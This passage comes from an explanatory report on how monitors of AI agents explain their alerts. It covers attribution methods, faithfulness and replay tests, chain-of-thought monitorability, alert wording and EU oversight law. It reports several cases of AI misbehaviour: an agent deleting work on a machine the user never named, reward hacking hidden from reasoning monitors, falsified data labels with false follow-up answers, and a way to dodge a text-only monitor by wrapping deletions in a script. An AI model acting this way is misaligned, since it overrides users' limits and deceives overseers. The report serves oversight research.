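A trace lists the values a rule used, the comparison it made and the result. For the rule about unnamed machines, it would show the machines on the user's list, the command's target and the failed match. Nothing else went into the decision, so the trace fully explains what made the monitor fire.

An overseer can trace a change-detection alert in a similar way. In the earlier CUSUM example, the running total passed its threshold of 4 in the seventh interval. Intervals 3 to 7 had added 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0, for a total of 4.5. The overseer can see from these amounts that the trouble built up gradually over the five intervals.

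A trace records only the parts of the system's behavior that the monitor measured. It includes the command's target but not what happened to the files. It also doesn't explain why the agent chose machine 5 or whether anyone needed the work there.

#### Shapley values

Many monitors combine their inputs in ways that no short rule can express. *Feature attribution* divides such a monitor's score among the features that went into it. A common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a group among its members. The value for feature i is

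φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the monitor's score when only the features in S have their actual values and the rest have ordinary ones. The second bracket is the change in score from adding feature i. The first is a weight, the share of all possible orders of adding the features in which exactly those in S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average effect of adding a feature, over every possible order.

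Suppose that a monitor uses two features of a command: whether it targets a machine the user did not name, and whether it destroys data. (The scores are invented.)

| Target | Command | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Named machine | Harmless | 0.02 |
| Unnamed machine | Harmless | 0.10 |
| Named machine | Destroys data | 0.20 |
| Unnamed machine | Destroys data | 0.90 |

With two features there are only two orders, each with a weight of one half. For the deletion on machine 5, the values are

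unnamed machine: ½ × (0.10 − 0.02) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.39

destroys data: ½ × (0.20 − 0.02) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.49

The Shapley values add up to 0.88, exactly the rise from the ordinary score of 0.02 to 0.90. They are attractive because they account for the whole score in this way.

The result could still mislead the user. Destroying data gets the larger share of the score, although the user had authorised deletions and the only mistake was running the command on the wrong machine. A user who read "main reason: the command destroys data" might dismiss the alert. Most of the score comes from the combination of the two features, which adds 0.62 beyond their separate effects. The formula splits that amount evenly between them, but it would be better for the alert to report the combination.

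An exact calculation also requires scoring more than a million sets when there are 20 features, so developers usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders. They must also decide what counts as an ordinary value. For a sentence in a transcript, they might delete it or replace it with a neutral one, and the two can give different results. Even when developers make these choices carefully, Shapley values only explain what made the monitor fire.

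#### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have prevented the alert. Software finds it by searching for the most similar case that would not have raised one. If the monitor above sends an alert for any score over 0.5, changing only the machine is enough, because the same deletion on machine 1 would have scored 0.20. The explanation could then be that the monitor would not have sent an alert if the agent had worked on a machine the user named.

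A harmless command on machine 5 would have been an equally small change and would have scored 0.10, but it is less useful to someone who wanted a deletion. The designer therefore has to decide which changes are worth reporting. In the CUSUM example, six failed commands instead of seven in the last interval would have brought the total to exactly 4 and prevented the alert, but an overseer would learn very little from this about a problem that had been building for 50 minutes.

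Preventing an alert doesn't necessarily prevent the damage. If a monitor reads only the text of each command, an agent could run deletions without triggering an alert by putting them in a script. A counterfactual about the monitor's input explains only why the monitor fired. To learn why the agent acted, somebody has to change the agent's circumstances and run it again.

#### Quoted evidence

A language-model reviewer can quote passages from the transcript to support its verdict. In the virtual machine case, two quotations would be enough: the instruction that names machines 1, 2 and 3, and the command that removes worktrees on machine 5. Software can search the transcript for each quotation and reject any that the reviewer made up.

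Quotations are best for showing what the system did. They can also help explain why it acted, if they come from its reasoning, and what is at stake, if they include a user's mention of unsaved work. But a reviewer can quote accurately and still leave out the decisive line, such as an earlier message in which the user allowed the removal of any idle machine. A quotation also doesn't prove that the quoted passage led to the verdict.

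#### A reason written by a language model

A written reason can address all four questions in a few sentences, which none of the other methods can do. OpenAI has used such reasons to study how its models fail in ordinary use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then assess whether the assistant's behavior might have caused the change. For each problem they find, the judges explain what went wrong, quote the evidence, describe the apparent effect on the user and give a severity score from 0 to 7. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

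One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but the wording left it unclear whether to delete only certain cells or whole rows. The assistant supplied code that deleted whole rows, without asking or making a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. The judge's explanation covered the ambiguous request, the assistant's assumption, the missing backup and the loss. It was less complete on why this happened. The assistant acted as if the user meant whole rows, but the conversation does not show whether it had considered the alternative.

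In another case, the reason for the flag differed from the problem. A user asked ChatGPT to rewrite messages pleading with someone for money, and it produced a polished request for a gift card. The search picked out the conversation because the messages described the user's distress. On closer reading, the judge found a possible scam in which the likely victim was the other person. Sheahan calls the discovery a fortunate catch. An alert that reported only the user's distress would have pointed the overseer to the wrong person.

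More capable judges found more of the real problems and gave severity scores closer to those of human experts, with GPT-5 doing better than OpenAI o3, and o3 better than o1. This is a reason to trust the judges to find problems, but the comparison did not test whether the passages they quoted had led to their verdicts. The judges also reviewed conversations that had already finished. The macro's fault became apparent only when the user ran it, so this explanation came too late to save the spreadsheet, though it could help OpenAI improve the model.

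### True reasons and faithful reasons

A *faithful explanation* names what actually caused the alert. An unfaithful explanation can still be true of the monitored system. Suppose a reviewer flags the virtual-machine transcript mainly because it contains a forced removal, and would have flagged the same command on machine 1. Its written explanation is that the agent deleted files on a machine the user had not named. The user can check that statement and act on it, but a developer who relied on it would wrongly expect the monitor to ignore authorised removals and to catch substitutions that involve no forced removal.

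The reason a language model gives for an alert may not have influenced its verdict, whichever it writes first. If the instructions ask for the verdict first, the reason comes too late to influence it. The model writes "misaligned" and then continues with text that fits. If the instructions ask for the reason first, the verdict can depend on it, but the model may already be likely to give one verdict after reading the transcript and then write a case for it. An overseer cannot tell from the wording whether the reason influenced the verdict.

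#### Removing the cited evidence

The most direct test is to remove the evidence that the explanation cites and run the monitor again. If the alert disappears, the evidence mattered. Borderline verdicts vary from one review to the next, and almost any edit could change them. The test therefore needs several reviews of each version and a comparison in which the tester removes an unrelated passage of similar length. (The counts are invented.)

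| Version of the transcript | Reviews that flag it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 |
| Cited evidence removed | 4 |
| Unrelated passage removed | 17 |

Removing the cited evidence lowered the flag rate from 90% to 20%, while removing the unrelated passage lowered it only to 85%. The difference of 65 percentage points between the two edited versions is the best measure of how much the evidence mattered. If the reviewer had still flagged 16 of the 20 versions without the evidence, the explanation would probably have been unfaithful.

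An alert that still appears after a deletion does not always show this, because the same fact can appear more than once. In the virtual-machine transcript, the agent later acknowledged that work on machine 6 might be gone, so a reviewer could infer the substitution even if the tester had deleted the commands. The tester would have to remove every trace of the fact, or change the machine numbers throughout so that the commands matched the instruction. Changing the numbers also avoids the strange gaps that deletions leave.

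If an alert disappears when the cited evidence is removed, the monitor needed that evidence. To find out whether the evidence was enough on its own, the tester can keep it and remove most of the rest. The example above uses 60 reviews for one alert, so a developer would normally run such tests on a sample of past alerts rather than while an overseer waits.

### Replaying the run to find the cause

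Editing a transcript tests the monitor, but finding out why the monitored system acted requires restoring the situation before the mistake, changing the supposed cause and letting the system continue. Anthropic uses such evidence when it judges why a model misbehaved. It examines how the behaviour changed in similar runs or in runs with something removed, as well as the model's apparent beliefs and the alternatives open to it.

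In the virtual machine case, a developer could return the agent to the moment after its failed search and run it 20 times with the original instruction and 20 times with an added sentence telling it to ask if a machine is missing. If the agent substituted other machines in 12 of the original runs and none of the changed ones, the lack of that sentence would be a credible part of the cause. The original runs are necessary because the agent might not repeat the substitution even without the added sentence. Running the same test with and without a system prompt that emphasises persistence would show whether that prompt contributed.

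#### How ReplayRCA works

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test how well language models diagnose other agents' failures. Earlier tests mostly compared a diagnosis with a label from a person or model. Labels can be wrong, and scoring against them rewards guessing. On existing test collections, always naming the last step as the decisive mistake is correct 67% to 96% of the time.

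In ReplayRCA, an agent works in the simulated back office of an online shop, where it handles refunds, product recalls and stock records. Software checks the final state of the shop exactly, down to the cent for refunds. When a run fails, a second model, the diagnoser, receives the whole transcript and learns that the run failed but not why. It must choose one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the agent's own action five times from the same point, as a placebo. The score is

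causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

Without the placebo, a diagnoser would get credit for repairs that a second attempt would have made anyway. Replaying the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time. Subtracting the placebo left these random replays with a causal repair of −0.6 points, or practically zero.

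Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three new attempts and rarely recovered from when replayed. This left 62 runs, averaging 66 steps each.

#### How well models diagnosed the failures

Of the 13 models, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. With so few runs, none of the differences between models remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

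In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the check failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed these repairs:

| Replacement action | Models | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Send a different email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
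| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Changing the refund at step 42 made the agent fail in cases where it would otherwise have succeeded. Someone who read only that diagnosis could not have known this.

Agreement among models was a poor substitute for the replay. GPT-6 Astra chose the step most popular among the other models in 87% of cases, more often than any other diagnoser, yet it came eighth in causal repair. A single model's diagnosis was not very stable either. When asked to diagnose every run a second time, GPT-6 Luna chose the same step 74% of the time. A company that asks several models why an agent failed would therefore still need to test the majority answer.

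A repair can also succeed without revealing the original cause. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 could repair the run, and so could entering the correct amount at step 40. Canale and Soulis count both, because an operator mostly needs a correction that works. A developer who wants to know why the agent skipped the policy would have to investigate further, for example by changing the agent's instructions.

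#### Explaining a failure and preventing one

The researchers also had models supervise the same runs as they unfolded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it, but it could intervene only once. It did not know whether the run would fail, and 25 runs that were going to succeed served as a check for false alarms. Four models did both tasks. (The causal repair scores are in percentage points and cover the 62 failing runs.)

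| Model | Repair after the failure | Repair during the run | Failing runs with an intervention | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol did significantly worse during the run than afterwards. It intervened in every failing run and in few of the others, so it could detect trouble but was weaker at choosing a correction. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, often early on, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. Afterwards, it usually placed the correction where the mistake was.

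One model out of four is weak evidence for a general gap. All the runs came from a single simulated shop, and small models did the work. Still, the results give a company reason to test a model separately for sending alerts and for explaining them.

Replay works well in this shop because the software can restore its exact state and checks that every recorded result comes out the same. An agent's real surroundings are harder to restore, since a company cannot unsend an email and a website may have changed. To test how realistic its simulated coding replays were, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol pick the genuine run from a pair, and Sol wrongly picked the simulated one 42% of the time. A perfect simulation would give 50%, so this one was good but still had detectable differences, some of which could affect what the agent does.

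### The agent's own reasoning as evidence

An agent's chain of thought is often the only direct evidence of why it acted. If GPT-5.6 Sol had written "these names are missing, so the user must mean the newer machines", the overseer would have reason to suspect a misunderstanding. If it had written "The user didn't forbid it", that would suggest it took the lack of a prohibition as permission.

In earlier work, OpenAI found that reasoning models often openly state an intention to cheat, sometimes writing "Let's hack". A second language model could use such statements to flag misbehaviour. OpenAI also warned in that work that training can teach models to hide their intentions, which is why it decided to leave rewards unchanged after a flag.

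Google has since measured this effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was becoming less common.

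The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run with the penalty was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google's policy, which, like OpenAI's, is not to train directly against its monitors.

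#### Less evidence from GPT-6 Astra

Reasoning can become less informative without a deliberate penalty. OpenAI reports that monitors can learn substantially less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's, though it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning. It measures *monitorability*, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. This is a more modest standard than faithfulness, because a monitor might correctly predict from the reasoning that an agent will delete files even if the reasoning gives the wrong motive.

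Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty and often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. In several tests, the difference between the models mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. Astra also tended to describe its conduct more mildly than Sol did. On impossible coding tasks, it often presented a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described getting around the restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

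Two tests showed a gap even in longer reasoning. In one, researchers added a patient's own opinion about the diagnosis to a medical question and measured whether the model's answers changed. Astra's answers did change, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, which made the patient's influence hard to detect. Like removing cited evidence, this test exposes an unfaithful reason because the researchers know what they changed and can compare the effect with the stated reason. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor should read both the reasoning and the final answers.

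The other test checks whether a coding agent destructively mishandles a user's protected changes during a normal task, which is close to what happened to the virtual machines. Sol had done well on it because it described planned deletions explicitly. If Astra deleted the wrong worktrees, an overseer might learn less from its reasoning, although the commands would still show what it had done. Monitors that could see only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol overall.

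#### Asking the agent afterwards

An overseer can also ask the agent why it did something. OpenAI found that asking follow-up questions and monitoring the resulting reasoning can make a model easier to monitor. But the answer still comes after the event, so it may be a justification rather than a memory of what led to the action, and it may be false. OpenAI reports that in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the model Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It answered some follow-up questions by repeating false claims or withholding corrections.

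Overseers outside the developer may have even less information, because they often receive summaries instead of the raw reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the AI Security Institute did not consistently receive these summaries when it tested Astra, and that up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. An alert based on such a run could still identify the command and the machine it affected. To explain the cause, it should quote any available reasoning and label it as the agent's own account, or list the cause as unknown if there is none.

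## Explanations that non-experts can use

An explanation can give the true reason for an alert and still be useless to the person who receives it. Suppose the user in the virtual-machine case was a project manager who had never heard of a worktree. An alert that the agent had force-removed worktrees on machine 5 would be accurate, but the manager could not tell from it that a colleague's unsaved changes might be gone. The manager knows what the agent was supposed to achieve, so describing the outcome would be enough.

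An explanation is understandable if its reader can say what happened, judge whether the user intended it, and choose the next step. Designers can test this by showing people an alert and asking which machines the agent changed, whether the user had asked for that, and what they would do now. If an agent was asked to delete files but did so on the wrong machine, a reader who can say only that it "deleted some files" has missed the error. Readers also need to know that pausing the agent won't restore the files, or they would choose the wrong next step.

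People can feel informed without being able to do any of this. *Improving SSL Warnings*, a paper on browser warnings by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, cites an earlier study in which a participant explained a warning by saying "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen". That might be a fair answer to a virus warning, but this warning was about someone intercepting the connection, which a Mac does not protect against. A survey that asked only whether the warning was clear could have counted this person as a success. Similarly, in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who had missed a defect were confident that their solution was correct.

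### What OpenAI tells Astra users

OpenAI's alerts for its Astra models show how much explanations of the same behaviour can vary. The monitor looks for actions that may go against the user's instructions, mainly transferring or accessing sensitive data and making destructive changes. When it pauses a chat in ChatGPT or Codex, the user can usually open the findings and read a full explanation. OpenAI asks the user to compare the explanation with what they intended and what the agent recently did, including its tool calls and outputs. If the user decides the actions were safe, they can let the agent continue, if that option is available. The monitor keeps running and can pause the chat again.

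Companies whose software connects to the models through OpenAI's API get much less. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, most of an alert record identifies the request, the model and the time. The explanation consists of a category and a short reason that OpenAI derives from it. The four categories are potentially unintended data transfer, potentially unintended data access, potentially unintended destructive activity, and "other". In the sample record, which is in the data access category, the reason is "Potentially unintended data access."

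The virtual-machine case would presumably fall under destructive activity, as would an agent emptying a customer database or clearing a temporary folder the user had forgotten to mention. A person who received only the category could not tell what had happened or whether the user had intended it.

| Where the alert arises | Explanation | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex, chat paused | Full explanation | The user reviews it and may be able to continue |
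| Mobile, chat ended | Possibly no details | The user checks the finished work but cannot resume the chat |
| API | A category and a matching phrase | The company looks up the request in its own records and cannot resume a stopped conversation |
| API with zero data retention | A category, with the reason left blank | Same as for other API customers |

Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep a customer's data. API customers with this arrangement lose little when the reason is blank, because the phrase that would appear there only repeats the category. They are at a greater disadvantage compared with a ChatGPT user who can read the full findings.

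#### Detail, privacy and devices

Privacy justifies some of this gap. A useful explanation of the virtual-machine case has to mention the user's instruction and the machines involved, and an explanation of a data leak might have to name files or customers. If OpenAI stored such an explanation, it would be keeping some of the data that the customer had asked it not to keep.

Detailed alerts can also spread private information within the customer's own company. If an agent opened a salary file without permission, an explanation that quoted the file would show the salaries to everyone who receives security alerts. OpenAI's webhook avoids this because it contains only an alert ID, and the customer's software needs separate permission to retrieve the record. But someone woken by an alert that showed only the ID wouldn't know what had happened, so the software should retrieve the record before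 it pages anyone.

The lack of detail on mobile is harder to justify on these grounds. A phone has less room for a long transcript but can easily display two sentences and a link. Someone who goes out while an agent is running will also probably see the alert on a phone first.

API customers can fill in much of the missing detail. OpenAI tells developers to keep the request and response IDs and the agent's tool calls, and to show the available information to the person responsible for the task. In the virtual-machine case, the company's software could use the response ID to find the commands that the agent had just run and display them next to the user's instruction. The mismatch between machine 5 and machines 1, 2 and 3 would then be easy to see. This requires no further data from OpenAI. But if the response contained dozens of commands, the software would also need a way to pick out the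 ones that mattered.

#### "A flag does not prove a mistake"

OpenAI reminds customers that a flag does not establish a mistake. The reminder is necessary because a user who took every flag as proof might throw away good work. *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the system may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity and tasks an agent has been working on for a long time.

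A disclaimer that accompanies every alert cannot help anyone tell a strong case from a weak one. Each alert would be more useful if it included the specific fact that could make it wrong. For the virtual machines, the alert could include the possibility that the user may have approved machine 5 in another conversation. Unlike the phrase "potentially unintended", this gives the user something they can check immediately.

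### What browser warnings achieved

Some of the best evidence on wording comes from web browsers, which have shown security warnings to a great many non-experts. Browsers use SSL to encrypt the connection to a website and confirm the site's identity. When either fails, the browser stops and asks the user whether to continue. Badly configured websites cause the same errors as real attacks, so many of these warnings are false, as are many alerts about agents.

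Many people heed browser security warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt observed more than 25 million of these warnings in ordinary use. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, but they continued past about 70% of Chrome's SSL warnings.

In 2014, Felt and colleagues at Google tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. They measured comprehension (whether people understood the danger) separately from compliance (whether they stayed off the site). The old 77-word text explained that the server had presented a certificate from an entity the operating system did not trust. The new text had 22 words. It was titled "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit card details.

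#### Comprehension

The researchers collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys, each of which showed a picture of a warning. They compared the new text with the existing text from Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Internet Explorer, all in the same plain layout.

One question was what might happen if the person ignored the warning while checking email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, and the other choice was that the computer might get malware. The new text raised correct answers from 37.7% to 49.2%. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so the old text had misled people, and those who saw the new text did about as well as if they had guessed.

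Another question asked what a hacker might see if the person ignored a warning on a bank's website. With each of the two Chrome texts, only 18% chose the correct answer, the bank statements. Most people understood that something was at risk but overestimated what, choosing "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer and photos their friends had posted.

Respondents did better at judging when a warning was likely to be real. Whichever warning text they saw, they considered an attack more likely when someone was paying bills online than when someone was watching films. This is reasonable, since banks rarely misconfigure their sites.

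#### Compliance

In the field experiment, the researchers randomly showed different warnings to users of early test versions of Chrome. Each warning appeared more than 4,000 times.

| Text | Design | Warnings after which the user stayed off the site |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone changed compliance by only 1.2 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce. The new design added another 26 points. It had a bright blue button for returning to safety and showed the link for continuing only after the user clicked "Advanced". When Google released the grey version to everyone, compliance rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty does not explain the improvement.

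This is good for safety but somewhat discouraging for explanation, because people can follow a recommendation without understanding the reason for it. Felt and colleagues considered comprehension the more important goal and wrote that they had failed to achieve it.

Higher compliance also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The researchers could not tell which warnings concerned real attacks, and some of the additional users who turned back were avoiding a harmless site. That mistake usually matters little, but an overseer who obeys every false alarm about an agent may lose hours of work and will not learn which alerts to trust. People who oversee agents therefore have a particular need to be able to judge alerts, not just obey them.

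### Rewriting a technical alert

A monitor might describe the virtual-machine case to an engineer like this (the alert is invented):

> This severity 3 alert is for a process termination and a forced worktree removal on host 5, which is outside the authorised set (hosts 1, 2 and 3). The namespace lookup failed. The classifier score was 0.94.

For the project manager, the same alert could have 55 words:

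> Unsaved work on machine 5 may be lost. The agent could not find machines 1, 2 and 3, so it began clearing machine 5 instead. It is now paused and has not touched machines 6 or 7. This may be a false alarm. Keep the agent paused unless you wanted machine 5 cleared. Show details.

The rewrite begins with the effect and leaves out the commands, because many readers will not read much past the first sentence. Felt and colleagues report that Chrome users made half of their decisions about SSL warnings within 2.1 seconds. At four words a second, that is enough time to read about eight words, which is the length of the rewrite's first sentence. Earlier studies of security warnings found that technical terms like "certificate" confused experienced users as well as beginners. In the survey, respondents did better on the question about the source of the threat with the version that left out these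 terms, though the old and new texts also differed in length and content.

Short alerts can leave out too much. Chrome's new text gave passwords, messages and credit cards as general examples, but people still could not tell which data was at risk. An alert about an agent can be more specific because it concerns one task. The machine numbers take up much of the rewritten alert, but the manager needs them to see the substitution. If the manager knows the machines by name, the alert should use those names.

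The recommendation to keep the agent paused has the best evidence, since the new Chrome design promoted one choice and had a large effect on behaviour. The alert should make "Keep paused" the prominent button and "Let it continue" less conspicuous. OpenAI's advice to leave a task stopped when in doubt also gives users a clear default. But the right default depends on the task. Pausing a clean-up is usually safe, but pausing an agent halfway through moving a live database could cause an outage. In that case, the alert might have to recommend finishing the current step first.

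Two sentences in the rewrite express uncertainty, one about whether work has been lost and the other about whether the alert is right. The reason to include them is mostly honesty, because Felt and colleagues did not compare the same warning with and without such words. But their respondents could combine a warning with what they knew about banks and film sites, which suggests that people can use their own knowledge to judge a doubtful alert. The last instruction lets the manager do this, since he or she knows whether anyone wanted machine 5 cleared.

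The alert should describe the agent as paused only if the software has confirmed the pause. A successful block in OpenAI's records does not confirm it. Until somebody has checked, the alert should read, "We have tried to pause it, but it may still be running."

"Show details" would reveal the user's instruction, the commands and a list of the affected files. An engineer could start there, while the manager could ignore it. Chrome's warning also put the technical cause under "Advanced". The researchers did not expect many people to read it, and the experiment did not separate its effect from the buttons' effect.

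Designers should still test these choices on the people who will receive the alerts. The Chrome team originally planned a bright yellow background because yellow is a standard warning colour, but grey worked better.

### Does more explanation mean better oversight?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer explanations help overseers by giving them more to check. The overseers were five language models, which reviewed restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant. Each had to accept or reject a recommendation after seeing the user's requirements, the candidate restaurants and a set of customer reviews.

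In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with a reasonable price, good food and good service. The correct answer was Le Sel. The flawed version recommended Chateau West, which was too expensive, and one review complained about an $80 meal. In all 19 such tasks, the evidence against a flawed recommendation was visible.

The researchers then changed only the assistant's account of its own work, which they call a procedural trace. Some reviews had no trace, and others had a short, four-step one. A detailed trace described the assistant as having checked each requirement, and the most elaborate one also described it as having re-examined the requirement that the flawed recommendation violated.

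| Trace | Flawed work accepted (misses) | Correct work rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 39% |
| Detailed | 0% | 60% |

With the detailed trace, the models rejected far more good work, though it did not lead them to accept bad work. They had hardly become better at telling the two apart, and had mostly lowered their threshold for rejection.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common flawed work is. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of all recommendations are flawed, the detailed trace is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Serious deviations by agents are much rarer than that. If one case in 100 were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be almost 1,500 times as harmful, because there would be 99 chances to reject good work for every chance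 to catch a mistake.

#### Labelling the evidence

The reviews in these tests did not identify the restaurant they described. A complaint about prices could have been about Le Sel or Chateau West, and the models often rejected a correct recommendation because of this ambiguity. It accounted for about 60% of the stated reasons for false alarms.

When the researchers labelled each review with its restaurant, that reason disappeared. With the most elaborate trace, false alarms fell from 96% to 65% for the worst-affected model, from 75% to 54% for another, and from 58% to 30% for a third. Alerts about agents can easily have the same defect. For example, "Files deleted; unsaved changes found" is ambiguous if the files were on machine 5 and the unsaved changes were on machine 6. Each piece of evidence should be labelled with its machine.

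Even with labels, more detailed traces led to more false alarms in the same three models, often because a model treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant had failed. The two Claude models in the test were much less affected. The worst-affected model's reported confidence did not help identify its errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected good work and 94.9 when it correctly accepted it.

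#### Do the results apply to people?

No people reviewed these tasks, so the percentages describe only five models and cannot be used to predict how a project manager would react. The traces also came from the assistant and defended its work, whereas the explanation in an alert comes from a monitor and gives reasons to think something is wrong. Readers could be too willing to stop an agent after reading a persuasive alert, or to let it continue after reading a persuasive account from the agent.

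Chen and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes helped people decide when to rely on an AI system, but also raised their confidence and led them to accept its output without improving their decisions. Accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy justifies is called *over-reliance*. Fluent writing probably contributes, because a smooth paragraph can look like the result of careful investigation even when there was none.

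People may also leave much of a long explanation unread. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, for example, skimmed their agents' reasoning. But neither those interviews nor the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues compared explanations of different lengths, so they can't show how much detail is best.

To find out, a company could show each version of an alert to one group of people in a case where the agent really did go wrong, and to another group in a case where the alert is false. Suppose it tests three versions with 100 people in each group. (The results are invented.)

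| Version | Stopped the agent when the alert was true | Stopped the agent when the alert was false | Correct decisions out of 200 | Readers who called it clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category only | 70 | 50 | 120 | 40% |
| Long, fluent explanation | 90 | 75 | 115 | 90% |
| Short explanation with the instruction and command side by side | 88 | 20 | 168 | 75% |

Readers like the long explanation best and catch the most real problems with it, but they also believe it when it is wrong, so they make fewer correct decisions than when they see only a category. The short explanation works because people can check it. A test with only true alerts would not have shown that readers believe wrong explanations, and the long explanation would have come out ahead, 90 to 88.

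### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classifies as high-risk. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* applies mainly to providers, the companies that supply such systems. They have to design each system so that the people assigned to oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Ability required by Article 14 | What it could mean for an agent's overseer |
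|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Know that the agent may substitute one machine for another |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Check the files before believing the agent's report that the clean-up succeeded |
| Interpret the output correctly | See which machine each command affected |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Reject the clean-up and restore what the agent removed |
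| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Pause the agent without leaving a half-finished change |

These abilities overlap with the practical definition of understanding, since they include interpreting what the system did and responding to it. But the article contains no comprehension test. Under it, people should remain aware of automation bias, yet someone well aware of it can still accept a convincing explanation that is wrong. The experience with Chrome suggests that providers would have to measure comprehension, because even careful writing did not produce it.

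Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also generally keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An OpenAI customer with zero data retention would therefore still need its own records if it used a model in a high-risk system.

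None of this applies yet. The rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as those covered by Annex I. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. It also relaxed a separate duty on companies, which previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI and now have to take measures to support that knowledge.

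Many agents may remain outside Article 14 even after those dates. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. That depends on whether the agent is part of a regulated product or intended for one of eight listed areas, including education and the administration of justice. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems that people deploy specifically to work alone. A general coding agent that clears virtual machines would probably not qualify as high-risk, so the project manager could not rely on Article 14 for an understandable alert.

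## What alert fatigue is and how it has been measured

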